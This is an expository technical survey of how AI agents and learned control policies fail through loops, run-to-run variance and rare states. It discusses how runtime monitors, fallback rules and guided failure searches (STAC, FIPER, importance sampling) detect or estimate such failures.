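| Repeated plan without progress | Searching for a missing file under one new name after another | May look normal |
| Loop in the surrounding software | A program rejects each answer and asks again | May not appear in the record of actions |

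Repeated plans are the hardest to spot because the actions can all differ. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent that assumed every database table had a creation-date column and kept inventing similar column names in its queries. They collected more than 3,100 runs from agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As tasks required more steps, planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures.

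The software around the model can also cause loops. A program may reject an answer in the wrong format and call the model again, or two agents may pass a task back and forth. If three nested layers of software each allow five attempts, one request can lead to 125 model calls. If one layer has no limit, the process may continue until someone stops it or the money runs out, and each round may send another email or place another order. Developers can look for such loops without running the agent by checking whether any path through the code can repeat a model or tool call without limit.

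### How often agents loop

*TIDE* (2026) introduces the *loop ratio*, the share of all actions that belong to loops. A *cycle* is a series of actions that leaves a state of the environment and returns to it, or a single action that changes nothing. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent has just completed an identical one. If an agent walks into a wall five times in a row during a run of 20 steps, the first attempt is only a cycle and the other four are loops, so the ratio is 20 percent. Going back to a hallway to try a different door does not count as a loop.

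The comparison covers 17 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on five text-based tasks. The table gives results for eight of the models on three tasks: FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes; BlocksWorld, where it rearranges stacks of blocks; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | Loop ratio, FrozenLake | Loop ratio, BlocksWorld | Loop ratio, WebShop | Success, FrozenLake |
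|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 51.0% | 17.5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 15.8% | 36.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 1.0% | 5.7% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9.8% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

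Small models often loop, while the strongest ones rarely do on these tasks. Larger models don't always loop less, however. The larger Qwen3 model looped less than the smaller one in BlocksWorld and WebShop but more on FrozenLake. Llama-3.1-8B seldom looped but still failed on 88 percent of the FrozenLake tasks. The models' action probabilities also tended to have unusually low entropy during loops, which indicates high confidence in the next action. This fits the idea that repetition reinforces itself, but overconfidence from the start could also cause loops.

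Agents that operate a phone or a computer from screenshots loop more. In recorded runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model of early 2025, had a loop ratio of 1.4 percent on the OSWorld desktop tasks but 21.6 percent on a set of Windows tasks. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, reached 32.6 percent on Android tasks. In the OSWorld runs, clicks made up between 31 and 57 percent of the looping actions, depending on the agent. Many of these agents probably selected a target but repeatedly clicked in the wrong place.

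### Whether loops cause failure

Zenkri and Brock studied loops using a *lockbox*, a mechanical puzzle whose four moving parts block one another in a hidden pattern. OpenAI's o1 model chose which part a robot arm would move, with a limit of 20 moves. It succeeded in 80 percent of trials both with camera images and with an exact description of the puzzle's state (ten trials each). It reached that success rate after 11 moves with images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misjudged the results of about a fifth of its moves when using images.

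To find out whether such mistakes could help, Zenkri and Brock ran 210 simulated trials with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and sometimes gave it a false report of what its last move had done. It solved the puzzle in 23 percent of trials when all reports were true and in about two-thirds when 40 percent were false. They defined a loop as a sequence of at least three moves that occurs twice or more in a trial. About 80 percent of trials contained a loop when all reports were true, and about a quarter fewer did when 40 percent were false. Groups of trials with a higher probability of a loop tended to have a lower success rate (correlation −0.69).

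This is weaker evidence that loops do harm than it seems, because a trial ends when the agent succeeds. An agent that picked one of the four parts at random for each move would repeat some sequence of three in roughly three-quarters of 20-move trials, but in fewer than a fifth of ten-move trials. Successful trials are shorter and leave less room for repeats, so the correlation between loops and success would be negative even if loops did no harm. Comparing only the first ten moves of each trial would remove most of this effect. The same caution applies to *TIDE*, which also reports worse results on tasks with more looping. Zenkri and Brock present loops as a possible explanation and note that their models are no longer state of the art.

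### Different results from identical starts

Because the model draws its actions at random, two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of customer-service tasks on a single attempt but only 25 percent on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the model would have completed only 0.61^8, or about 2 percent, of the tasks on all eight attempts. The 25 percent result shows that the model was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

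Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined 22 models that had each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 12.5 percent succeeded every time, 65 percent failed every time and 22.5 percent had mixed results. The 22.5 percent figure understates how common unreliability is, because a model with a 90 percent chance of success on a task will succeed in all three runs 73 percent of the time.

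Lee then asked what separated successes from failures when the same model did the same task. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the same family of models. He scored each run by the overlap between its tools and this list:

overlap = number of tools in both / number of tools in either.

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average, which corresponds to a 5-point higher chance of success. The difference was not detectable in the first half of a run and grew toward the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. When a tool call failed, the agents tried the same tool again about 47 percent of the time, whether or not the run later succeeded.

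Lee concludes that straying from the usual path causes failure and makes further straying more likely, but other explanations are possible. An agent may try unusual tools because its run is already failing, and a single detour can take several calls in a row without any of them causing the next. Lee concedes that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome. He estimates that restarting the lowest-overlap third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. His data include no such restarts, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as a successful one.

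Runs also differ in smaller ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 short tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. He compared the order of tool calls in two runs by

similarity = 1 − (insertions, deletions and substitutions needed) / (length of the longer run).

A run that searches, reads and sends has a similarity of 0.67 to one that only searches and sends. The average similarity was 0.87. The details of the calls, such as search terms and dates, had a lower average overlap of 0.69. When the order of tools was consistent, 90.2 percent of results were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when it was not. Variation in the details made no significant difference to correctness.

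When two of Yagubyan's runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time. This may be compatible with Lee's finding that failing runs become different from successful ones late. Lee's tasks took about 20 calls, while Yagubyan's took only two or three on average, so two steps were most of a run. Two runs can also differ early without either being more likely to fail.

### A variance factor that mostly restates success rates

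Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks, three times each with two kinds of agent software. They define a *variance amplification factor* as the variance in success across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. The factor ranged from 0.26 to 2.60, and the best models had the highest values. They interpret high values as a sign of capability, because a weak model fails on nearly all long tasks and its results hardly vary.

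If a proportion p of attempts succeeds, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). The table gives the factor calculated from the average success rates alone.

| Model | Success, tasks up to 30 minutes | Success, longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
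| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. The last two columns are nearly the same, so the factor adds little information beyond the success rates. The factor also measures differences between tasks, not between repeated runs of one task, so a model that always succeeds on the same 83 percent of long tasks would have the same factor.

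Khanal and colleagues also look for *meltdowns*, in which an agent's behaviour becomes disorganised. They compute the entropy of the tools used in the last five calls,

H = −(sum over tools i of p_i × log₂ p_i),

where p_i is the share of calls to tool i. They flag a run when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. On the longest tasks this happened in 19 percent of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13 percent of MiniMax M2.5's, but in 4 percent or less for the other eight models.

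The low figures do not show that those models avoided loops. Over five calls, using one tool gives an entropy of zero, alternating between two gives 0.97 bits, and using three gives at most 1.52 bits. Only a run that uses at least four different tools in five calls can trigger the alarm, so a tight loop registers as orderly work.

### Runs that go wrong for weeks

Longer deployments give an early mistake more time to do damage. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks that last for simulated weeks, such as sending a daily news digest or warning of events before a prediction market reacts. It replays real news, prices and social media posts from after 1 March 2026, and the agents decide when to wake up and act. Jin and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen3.7-plus, with three to six runs per set-up.

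Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or the wake-up method. One run with a Claude Haiku model delivered its digests normally for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver the rest on the last day. Agents tended to choose a wake-up interval at the start and keep it. In a task about predicting popular Reddit posts, a Qwen3.7-plus agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. Another Qwen agent woke on schedule but did nothing each time.

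These agents stuck to a bad choice instead of thrashing. The resulting losses vary more between runs than losses from separate mistakes do. Suppose an agent has to send 28 daily digests and misses 10 percent on average. If the misses are independent, the number missed per run has a standard deviation of 1.6. If instead one run in ten misses all 28, the mean is still 2.8 but the standard deviation is 8.4. Adding more days to the test reduces the standard deviation as a share of the total number of digests in the first case, but not in the second.

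Early feedback helped with some of these failures. Jin and colleagues ran three agents side by side, accepted only the output of the one with the best record so far, and dropped the others within a week. On the Reddit task, this raised the mean score in every set-up they tried. For GPT-5.6-luna with a simple sleep command, the mean rose from 43.3 to 49.2 and the standard deviation fell from 11.3 to 8.2. The cost rose by about 60 percent on average. The method did not consistently improve the news warnings, where poor strategies were harder to recognise in the first few days.

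### How much shorter tasks become at higher reliability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half of the time. It also reports a horizon for 80 percent success, which is always shorter. A simple model shows by how much. If an agent fails at a constant rate per unit of task length, it succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50 percent horizon. The horizon for a success rate q is then

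h × log₂(1/q).

The horizon is 0.32h for q = 80 percent and 0.0145h for q = 99 percent. A model with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about nine minutes. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so real success curves may fall more gradually than this, which would put the horizons even further apart.

Khanal and colleagues found a similar difference. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, succeeded on 90 percent of tasks that take a person 5 to 30 minutes, 79 percent of those that take 30 minutes to two hours, and 67 percent of longer ones. An operator who accepts a 50 percent success rate could give it tasks from all three groups, but one who requires 80 percent could give it only tasks that take a person up to about half an hour.

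As Khanal and colleagues point out, a horizon does not show whether the model succeeds half the time on every task or every time on half of them. An operator can handle the second case by learning which tasks to avoid. A horizon also does not measure how bad a failure is. An agent that gives up after a minute counts as one failure, and so does an agent that works for a day and then corrupts the files.

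### Heavy-tailed cost or only high variance

These studies show high variance and, in the longest runs, separate clusters of very bad outcomes, but none establishes a heavy tail. Success rates, loop ratios and scores out of 100 all have a maximum, so they cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Cost could be, but none of the studies fits a tail to it, and all of them cut off long runs. *TIDE* measures progress over at most 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. Yagubyan allowed ten rounds of tool calls. Khanal and colleagues stopped runs that used too many tokens, the units of text that a model reads. They also stopped any agent that made the same call three times within six steps, which removes the runs needed to study loops.

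A short limit can make quite different tails look alike. Suppose one agent has a 10 percent chance of leaving its loop in each round. Another becomes more fixed in its habit, so its chance of leaving in round k is 1/(k + 1). The probability that it is still looping after n rounds is

(1/2) × (2/3) × … × (n/(n + 1)) = 1/(n + 1),

a power law with α = 1. After 30 rounds, 4 percent of the first agent's loops continue and 3 percent of the second's. A benchmark that reports only how many runs reach a 30-round limit would find almost no difference. After 300 rounds, the first agent has practically no loops left, while one in 300 of the second's continues. This is also the tail derived earlier for cycles whose chance of escape varies between episodes, so the lengths of loops cannot by themselves show that repetition reinforces itself.

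The price of a run can have a heavier tail than its length, because the model rereads the whole context at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 500n² tokens in total over n steps, or 1.3 million for 50 steps and 500 million for 1,000. If the number of steps follows a power law with index α, this total has index α/2. The total is heavy-tailed even if the number of steps is exponentially distributed, as with the earlier losses that grew with the square of time. The quadratic growth ends when the context reaches its maximum size, because the model then reads the same number of tokens at each further step. Jin and colleagues' agents, for example, kept at most 60,000 tokens in most tasks.

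Jin and colleagues ended a run when its budget ran out, so the recorded costs have a firm upper limit. In one set-up, the Qwen3.7-plus agents had covered only 17 percent of the simulated period by then, on average. The researchers also excluded stronger models if cheaper ones from the same family already used up $20 in a single run. Runs that would have cost more therefore appear as low scores or are missing from the results.

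A tester can still learn something about the tail from limited runs by recording which ones hit the limit. If run lengths x_i above some minimum x_m follow a power law, the usual estimate of the tail index is

α = d / (sum over all runs of ln(x_i / x_m)),

where d counts only the runs that ended by themselves, and runs that hit the limit enter the sum at the limit. Suppose 90 runs last longer than ten steps, a limit of 30 steps stops 30 of them, and the average of ln(x_i / 10) for the other 60 is 0.45. The estimate is then 60/(27 + 33), or 1.0. Treating the stopped runs as finished gives 1.5, and leaving them out gives 2.2. The correct figure implies an infinite mean length without a limit, whereas the last implies a finite mean and variance. All three assume that the power law continues beyond 30 steps, which only longer runs can confirm.

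A step limit also caps only the harm that grows with the number of steps. An agent that sends one email per step can send at most 50 in 50 steps, but it can delete a database with a single mistaken command on the first step.

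## Measuring switching and uncertainty state by state

An operator who records every observation, action and cost can measure how often a policy switches, in which states, and whether high-cost episodes involve more switching than others. Unlike the Lyapunov exponents described earlier, these measures need no extra runs from altered states. Determining whether switching caused a loss requires an experiment.

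### What recorded actions reveal

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Share of steps at which the action differs from the previous one | Close to 100 percent for almost any continuous action |
| Reversal rate | Share of steps that complete the pattern A, B, A | Misses longer cycles such as A, B, C, A |
| Time between switches | Number of steps for which each action lasts | Ignores the size of each change |
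| Mean action change | Average of ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖ | Has no meaning if actions are unordered categories |
| Smoothness score | Average amplitude of the action signal, weighted by frequency | Does not show when the oscillation happened |

The time between switches is most useful as a distribution, because policies with the same switch rate can space their switches differently. Suppose two policies each switch 20 times in 1,000 steps, a rate of 2 percent. The first switches every 50 steps, while the second switches on 20 consecutive steps and then repeats one action. The median time between switches is 50 steps for the first policy and one step for the second.

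For continuous actions, a tester can count a reversal whenever the action rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, by more than a set tolerance. Because the count depends on the tolerance, the tolerance should be larger than the sensor noise and the same for every policy. Mean action change needs no tolerance but, like the temporal penalty in CAPS, it can be the same for a steady rise and a zigzag.

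The smoothness score, which Mysore and colleagues introduced with CAPS, does separate slow movement from fast. It splits the recorded actions into n frequency components and computes

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × (M_1 f_1 + M_2 f_2 + … + M_n f_n),

where M_i is the amplitude of the component with frequency f_i, and f_s is the number of actions per second. A lower score means smoother actions. Engineers often look for a peak in the frequency spectrum instead, but Mysore and colleagues found that the signals from neural networks did not always have one.

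Two properties of the formula affect comparisons between failed and successful runs. The same steady oscillation scores twice as high in a run half as long, because n is proportional to run length. A walker that falls early can therefore score worse than one that oscillates just as much and stays up. The score is also highly sensitive to isolated jumps. A single one-step jump from 0 to 1 and back scores about 0.5/n, while an action that alternates between two steps at 0 and two steps at 1 for the entire run scores only about 0.35/n.

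Scores also differ widely between tasks. In *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022), CAPS lowered the steering score from 93 to 20, whereas all the benchmark scores Mysore and colleagues report are below 0.05. Even for one task, scores from simulation can be misleading. Drone policies that Mysore and colleagues trained with only the temporal penalty had scores about twenty times as high in real flights as in simulation.

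### Splitting the measures by visitation frequency

Suppose a policy has a switch rate of 2 percent in 99.9 percent of its steps and 45 percent in the rarest 0.1 percent. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 45 = 2.04 percent.

In a test of 100,000 steps, the overall switching rate has a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points even if the steps are independent, so the excess switching in the rarest group can't be detected from the overall rate. That group contains 100 steps and about 45 switches, whereas a rate of 2 percent would give two. Splitting the data into groups makes the problem obvious without any further testing.

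To form the groups, the tester needs to estimate how common each state was in training. If there are few distinct states, the tester can count how often each one occurs. For continuous states, a simple method is to measure the distance r from each recorded state to, say, its 20th-nearest neighbour in the training data. A larger r means a lower density. In d dimensions, the density estimate is proportional to 1/r^d, so with 17 state variables, doubling the distance lowers the estimate by a factor of about 130,000. Such figures mean little by themselves, but grouping requires only the order of the distances. That order depends on the units of each variable, so the tester should rescale the variables first and check that other reasonable scalings give similar groups.

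Each measure should then be computed separately for, say, the most common 90 percent of steps, the next 9 percent, the next 0.9 percent and the rarest 0.1 percent. A switch counts toward the state in which the policy chose the new action. The results should include each group's share of steps in deployment and the number of separate visits to the group, since steps from one visit are not independent.

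A high switch rate in rare states may be harmless or even useful, as the deliberate scaling activity in the cluster study was. The tester therefore compares the worst episodes, such as the 1 percent with the largest losses, with ordinary ones. The comparison should use periods of equal length that end before the loss begins, because a robot that has already fallen may thrash about as a result. It should also match episodes by the states they visited. Suppose 60 percent of the worst episodes contain a burst of switching, compared with 3 percent of ordinary ones. If 58 percent of the ordinary episodes that reached the same rare states also contain a burst, switching helps little in predicting the loss once the tester knows that the policy reached those states.

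### Holding the action to test for cause

To find out whether switching causes the loss, the tester can restart a simulator from the states just before each burst and change only the switching. The policy acts normally in one set of runs, while in the other the simulator holds each action the policy chooses for several steps before the policy chooses again. Both sets use the same traffic, sensor noise and other random inputs, so the difference in loss comes from the hold.

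Holding an action also changes how often the policy takes each action, so a better result could mean only that the held action was the right one. Alternating more slowly separates the two explanations because it reduces switching without changing the mix of actions. Suppose a policy switches its target between 10 and 11 servers every minute, and a server needs five minutes to start. The eleventh server never becomes ready, although the company pays for 30 start-ups an hour. If the simulator instead keeps the target at 11 for ten minutes and then at 10 for ten minutes, the target is still 11 half the time, but the eleventh server now runs for 15 minutes of every hour, with only three start-ups. If the backlog is also smaller, the switching caused the extra backlog, since the mix of actions stayed the same.

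A hold that makes things worse is harder to interpret, because the switching may have been useful or the policy may be unable to cope with the delay. Mysore and colleagues put several standard filters between a trained policy and a simple system. Two caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Testers should therefore try several hold lengths and also apply the same holds in ordinary states, which shows how much harm the delay does by itself.

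The smoothing studies described earlier compared separately trained policies instead of running this test. Those policies may differ in much more than how often they switch.

### Three signals of uncertainty

Switching is visible only after it has begun, so an operator would also like to know when a policy is in a state it may handle badly. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares three signals for detecting such states.

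*Novelty* measures how much recent states differ from those in training. Rotman and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data and labels anything outside it as unfamiliar.

*Disagreement between policies* requires several policies trained in the same way from different random starting parameters. If policy i assigns the action probabilities π_i and their average is π̄, the disagreement is

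U_π = the sum over i of KL(π_i ‖ π̄),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier. If two policies are certain of one action and a third is certain of another, the disagreement is 1.9.

*Disagreement between value estimates* uses one policy but several networks that estimate its future reward:

U_V = the sum over i of |V_i − V̄|,

where V̄ is the average estimate. For estimates of 10, 11 and 12, the disagreement is 2.

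Novelty depends only on the input, so it can trigger an alarm in an unfamiliar state that the policy handles well. Disagreement could in principle stay low in such a state, because it depends on the output, and rise in a familiar state where training went badly.

### Switching to a fallback in video streaming

Rotman and colleagues tested the signals on Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses the picture quality of each few seconds of an online video. The fallback policy was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that works well on many networks. The score for a whole video was

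the sum of R_n − μ × the sum of T_n − the sum of |R_(n+1) − R_n|,

where R_n is the data rate chosen for segment n, T_n is the time the viewer waits for it, and μ is the penalty for waiting. The last term penalises switching directly. Without any waiting, a constant rate of 2 scores about 2 per segment, while alternating between 1 and 3 scores about 0, although the average rate is the same.

The novelty detector used the mean and standard deviation of recent network speeds, and the fallback took over after three unfamiliar readings in a row. For each disagreement signal, Rotman and colleagues trained five neural networks and dropped the two outputs furthest from the average. The fallback took over when the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for a set number of steps. This rule misses cases where the neural networks disagree strongly but by a constant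 amount, because the variance is then zero.

The tests used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated from probability distributions. When training and test conditions matched, Pensieve scored higher than Buffer-Based in all six cases. Adding a fallback lowered Pensieve's score but kept it above Buffer-Based's. To make the comparison fair, the team set the thresholds so that all three signals gave the same score in these matched conditions.

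In the 30 combinations where training and test conditions differed, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved its mean, median and worst scores. Novelty gave the highest mean and the highest minimum, and value disagreement gave the highest maximum. Policy disagreement did much worse than the other two, with a mean below that of random choice.

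Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained policies may all be good but different, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. Matching the score in those conditions then requires a high disagreement threshold, which misses real trouble. The simulated humanoids that each balanced in their own posture fit this explanation. The novelty signal also trained fastest, in less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for a policy and four for a value network.

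These results support using a fallback when the whole environment changes, but they provide less evidence about whether one helps in a rare state within familiar conditions. Each of the 30 scores also summarises a combination of conditions, so the worst score is not the score of the worst video session.

### Monitoring the consistency of robot actions

Robot policies that output action chunks provide another signal. The policy plans h actions, carries out the first k, and then plans again, so two successive plans overlap for h − k time steps. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called STAC, which samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between successive sets over the steps they share. It uses many samples because comparing single plans would raise false alarms when a task has several good solutions.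 STAC adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is set from successful runs by a method called *conformal prediction*. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, the chance that its total exceeds the highest of M earlier totals is at most 1/(M + 1). Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent therefore requires at least 19 successful runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 in simulation but only ten on a real robot, where the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was 9 percent. The method does not guarantee that the monitor detects any failures.

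*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines novelty with the entropy of the sampled actions, which is low when the samples fall into a few distinct plans and high when they scatter. Its monitor, FIPER, sums each signal over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. The table gives the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs with a false one.

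| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Two simulated robots closing a box | 99% | 6% |
| STAC | Real robot pushing a chair, 20 runs | 80% | 10% |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | Average of five tasks | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, cautious threshold | Average of five tasks | 72% | 16% |
| Alarm if either FIPER signal is high, sensitive threshold | Average of five tasks | 100% | 95% |

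The cautious threshold was supposed to limit false alarms to between 1 and 10 percent, but that limit applies only in conditions like those of the calibration runs, and most of the test runs took place in altered conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered examples.

Novelty alone can be almost useless in such conditions. In the box task, Agia and colleagues tried three monitors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, all three raised an alarm in every successful run.

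STAC did less well in later tests. Römer and colleagues found that its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, ranged from 48 percent for sorting blocks, about the level of guessing, to 88 percent for the chair. They argue that a running total detects failed runs largely because these last longer, which gives little warning. *SAFE* (2025) measured the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. On tasks the detectors had not seen in training, this was about 85 percent for STAC with one robot policy and 48 percent with another. *SAFE* trains a detector on the policy's internal activations from both successful and failed runs, and the better of its two versions averaged 78 percent on unseen tasks.

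A cheaper version of the consistency signal needs only one plan at a time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive plans:

TCE_t = (1 / ((h − k) D)) × the sum over the shared steps of ‖old plan − new plan‖²,

where D is the number of quantities in each action. If the policy plans only one action at a time, nothing overlaps, and they use the squared change from one action to the next. A small network combines this signal with the overall size of the planned actions. Using only the first quarter of each run, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 74 percent of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 65 percent for the same version of *SAFE*.

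The results on a real robot were much weaker. The detector, trained only in simulation with a different robot, classified 11 of 24 runs correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct for at least 12. The two competing detectors classified one and five runs correctly.

Many of these studies count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a success, even if it comes too late to help. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead scores individual time steps and compares the first alarm with the moment the failure began.

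When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 6 percent, as STAC did in the box task, and the policy fails once in 1,000 runs. The monitor would raise about 60 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm stops the robot, the false alarms may do more harm than the failure, but the monitor may still be worthwhile if an alarm only hands control to a fallback that works nearly as well as the policy.

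### Confident errors

A policy can be wrong without switching or showing any uncertainty. Suppose a faulty sensor reports low traffic while requests pile up. The readings look like those from an ordinary quiet night, so their novelty is low. Five policies trained on the same data would all remove servers, and five value networks would all predict good outcomes. Disagreement between networks that differ only in their random starting parameters can reveal errors that depend on those parameters, but not errors that all the networks make because of their shared data or a shared blind spot.

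Agia and colleagues found that STAC detected only 44 percent of failures in tests where the robot mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off course. Language-model agents can also fail consistently, with a high loop ratio, high confidence and a switch rate of zero.

Detecting these errors requires evidence about the task's progress. Agia and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify whether the robot was failing, based on a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit. Combining the model with STAC raised the detection rate from 44 to 93 percent and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The video was necessary because GPT-4o classified every successful run in the box task as a failure when given a single image. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues relied on STAC to detect erratic behaviour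 that needed a quick response.

In many systems, a direct measurement can replace the video. The queue methods described earlier switch to a trusted rule when the backlog is too long, however confident the learned policy is. In the sensor example, a count of unanswered requests would reveal the problem if it came from a separate source. Such a check works only if the loss builds up slowly enough for someone to act. It may save a service whose backlog grows over an hour, but it would come too late for a car whose policy confidently steers it into a wall.

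## Searching for rare failures before deployment

By the rule of three, a policy that completes 100,000 test episodes without failing could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. Developers with a simulator can avoid such long tests by concentrating on the conditions most likely to cause failures. They may want to find a failure and study its cause, or to estimate how often the policy will fail in deployment.

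Finding a failure does not show how often it will occur in deployment. Suppose a search finds that the server policy from earlier removes servers during a traffic surge if half of them are restarting. The company has a fault to fix, but it does not know whether these conditions occur every week or once a century. A search that finds nothing does not put an upper bound on the failure rate in deployment either, because the rule of three applies only to the conditions tested. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that earlier work on sequential systems focused on finding individual failures, and develops two methods for estimating their probability.

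Searching for failures is easy to confuse with estimating how often they occur. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained a search program to change a simulated robot's surroundings, such as the colour of the table, until the robot's policy failed. They interpret the probability that the program chooses a change as the robot's probability of failure after that change. But the choice probabilities always add up to 1. With 20 possible changes, a policy that always failed and one that never failed could both get 5 percent for every change. The choice probabilities can rank one policy's weaknesses, but they are not failure rates. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low choice probability does not necessarily mean a low probability of failure.

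### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A reliable policy gives developers few failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore used earlier, weaker versions of a policy to learn where it was likely to fail. In one simulated task, the policy drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing from a random initial pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as the whole training run would have a 6.5 percent chance of showing no failure.

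The method trains a neural network to predict

f(x) = the probability that the policy fails from starting condition x.

The network is trained on starting conditions and outcomes recorded while the policy was still learning, when it failed more often. The network also receives the policy's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions, because both affect how often the policy fails.

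To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted f, and repeated this until the policy failed. Predicting f takes much less computation than running an episode, so rejecting thousands of candidates adds little computation.

The table compares this with random testing. The search figures are medians over five policies per task. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence.

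| Task | Search, random | Search, guided | Median saving in search | Estimation, random | Estimation, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, random search would take 77 hours on average. Guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, also beat random search for most humanoids. For one humanoid it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed from others.

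### Turning guided tests into a failure rate

The share of guided tests that fail is much higher than the true failure rate, so the tester has to correct for the choice of tests. Importance sampling does this with weights. Let p(x) be the probability density of starting condition x in deployment and q(x) its density in the test. The estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) × the sum over failed tests of p(x_i) / q(x_i).

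If a condition appears 100 times as often in the test as in deployment, each failure under that condition counts as a hundredth of a failure when estimating the deployment failure rate. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every condition from which the policy can fail.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × f(x)^(1/2). To sample this way, they draw a starting condition x from p and run it with probability f(x)^(1/2). If they don't run it, they draw another.

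An example shows why the square root matters. Suppose one start in 1,000 is difficult and fails 1 percent of the time, while the others fail once in 100 million episodes. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 100,000, and random testing needs about 10 million episodes to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent. Sampling with f^(1/2) divides the tests about equally between difficult and ordinary starts and needs only 40,000 episodes for the same precision. Sampling in proportion to f itself would spend 99.9 percent of tests on difficult starts and still need 10 million, because ordinary starts would be so rare in the test that a single failure from one would carry a weight of about 1,000.

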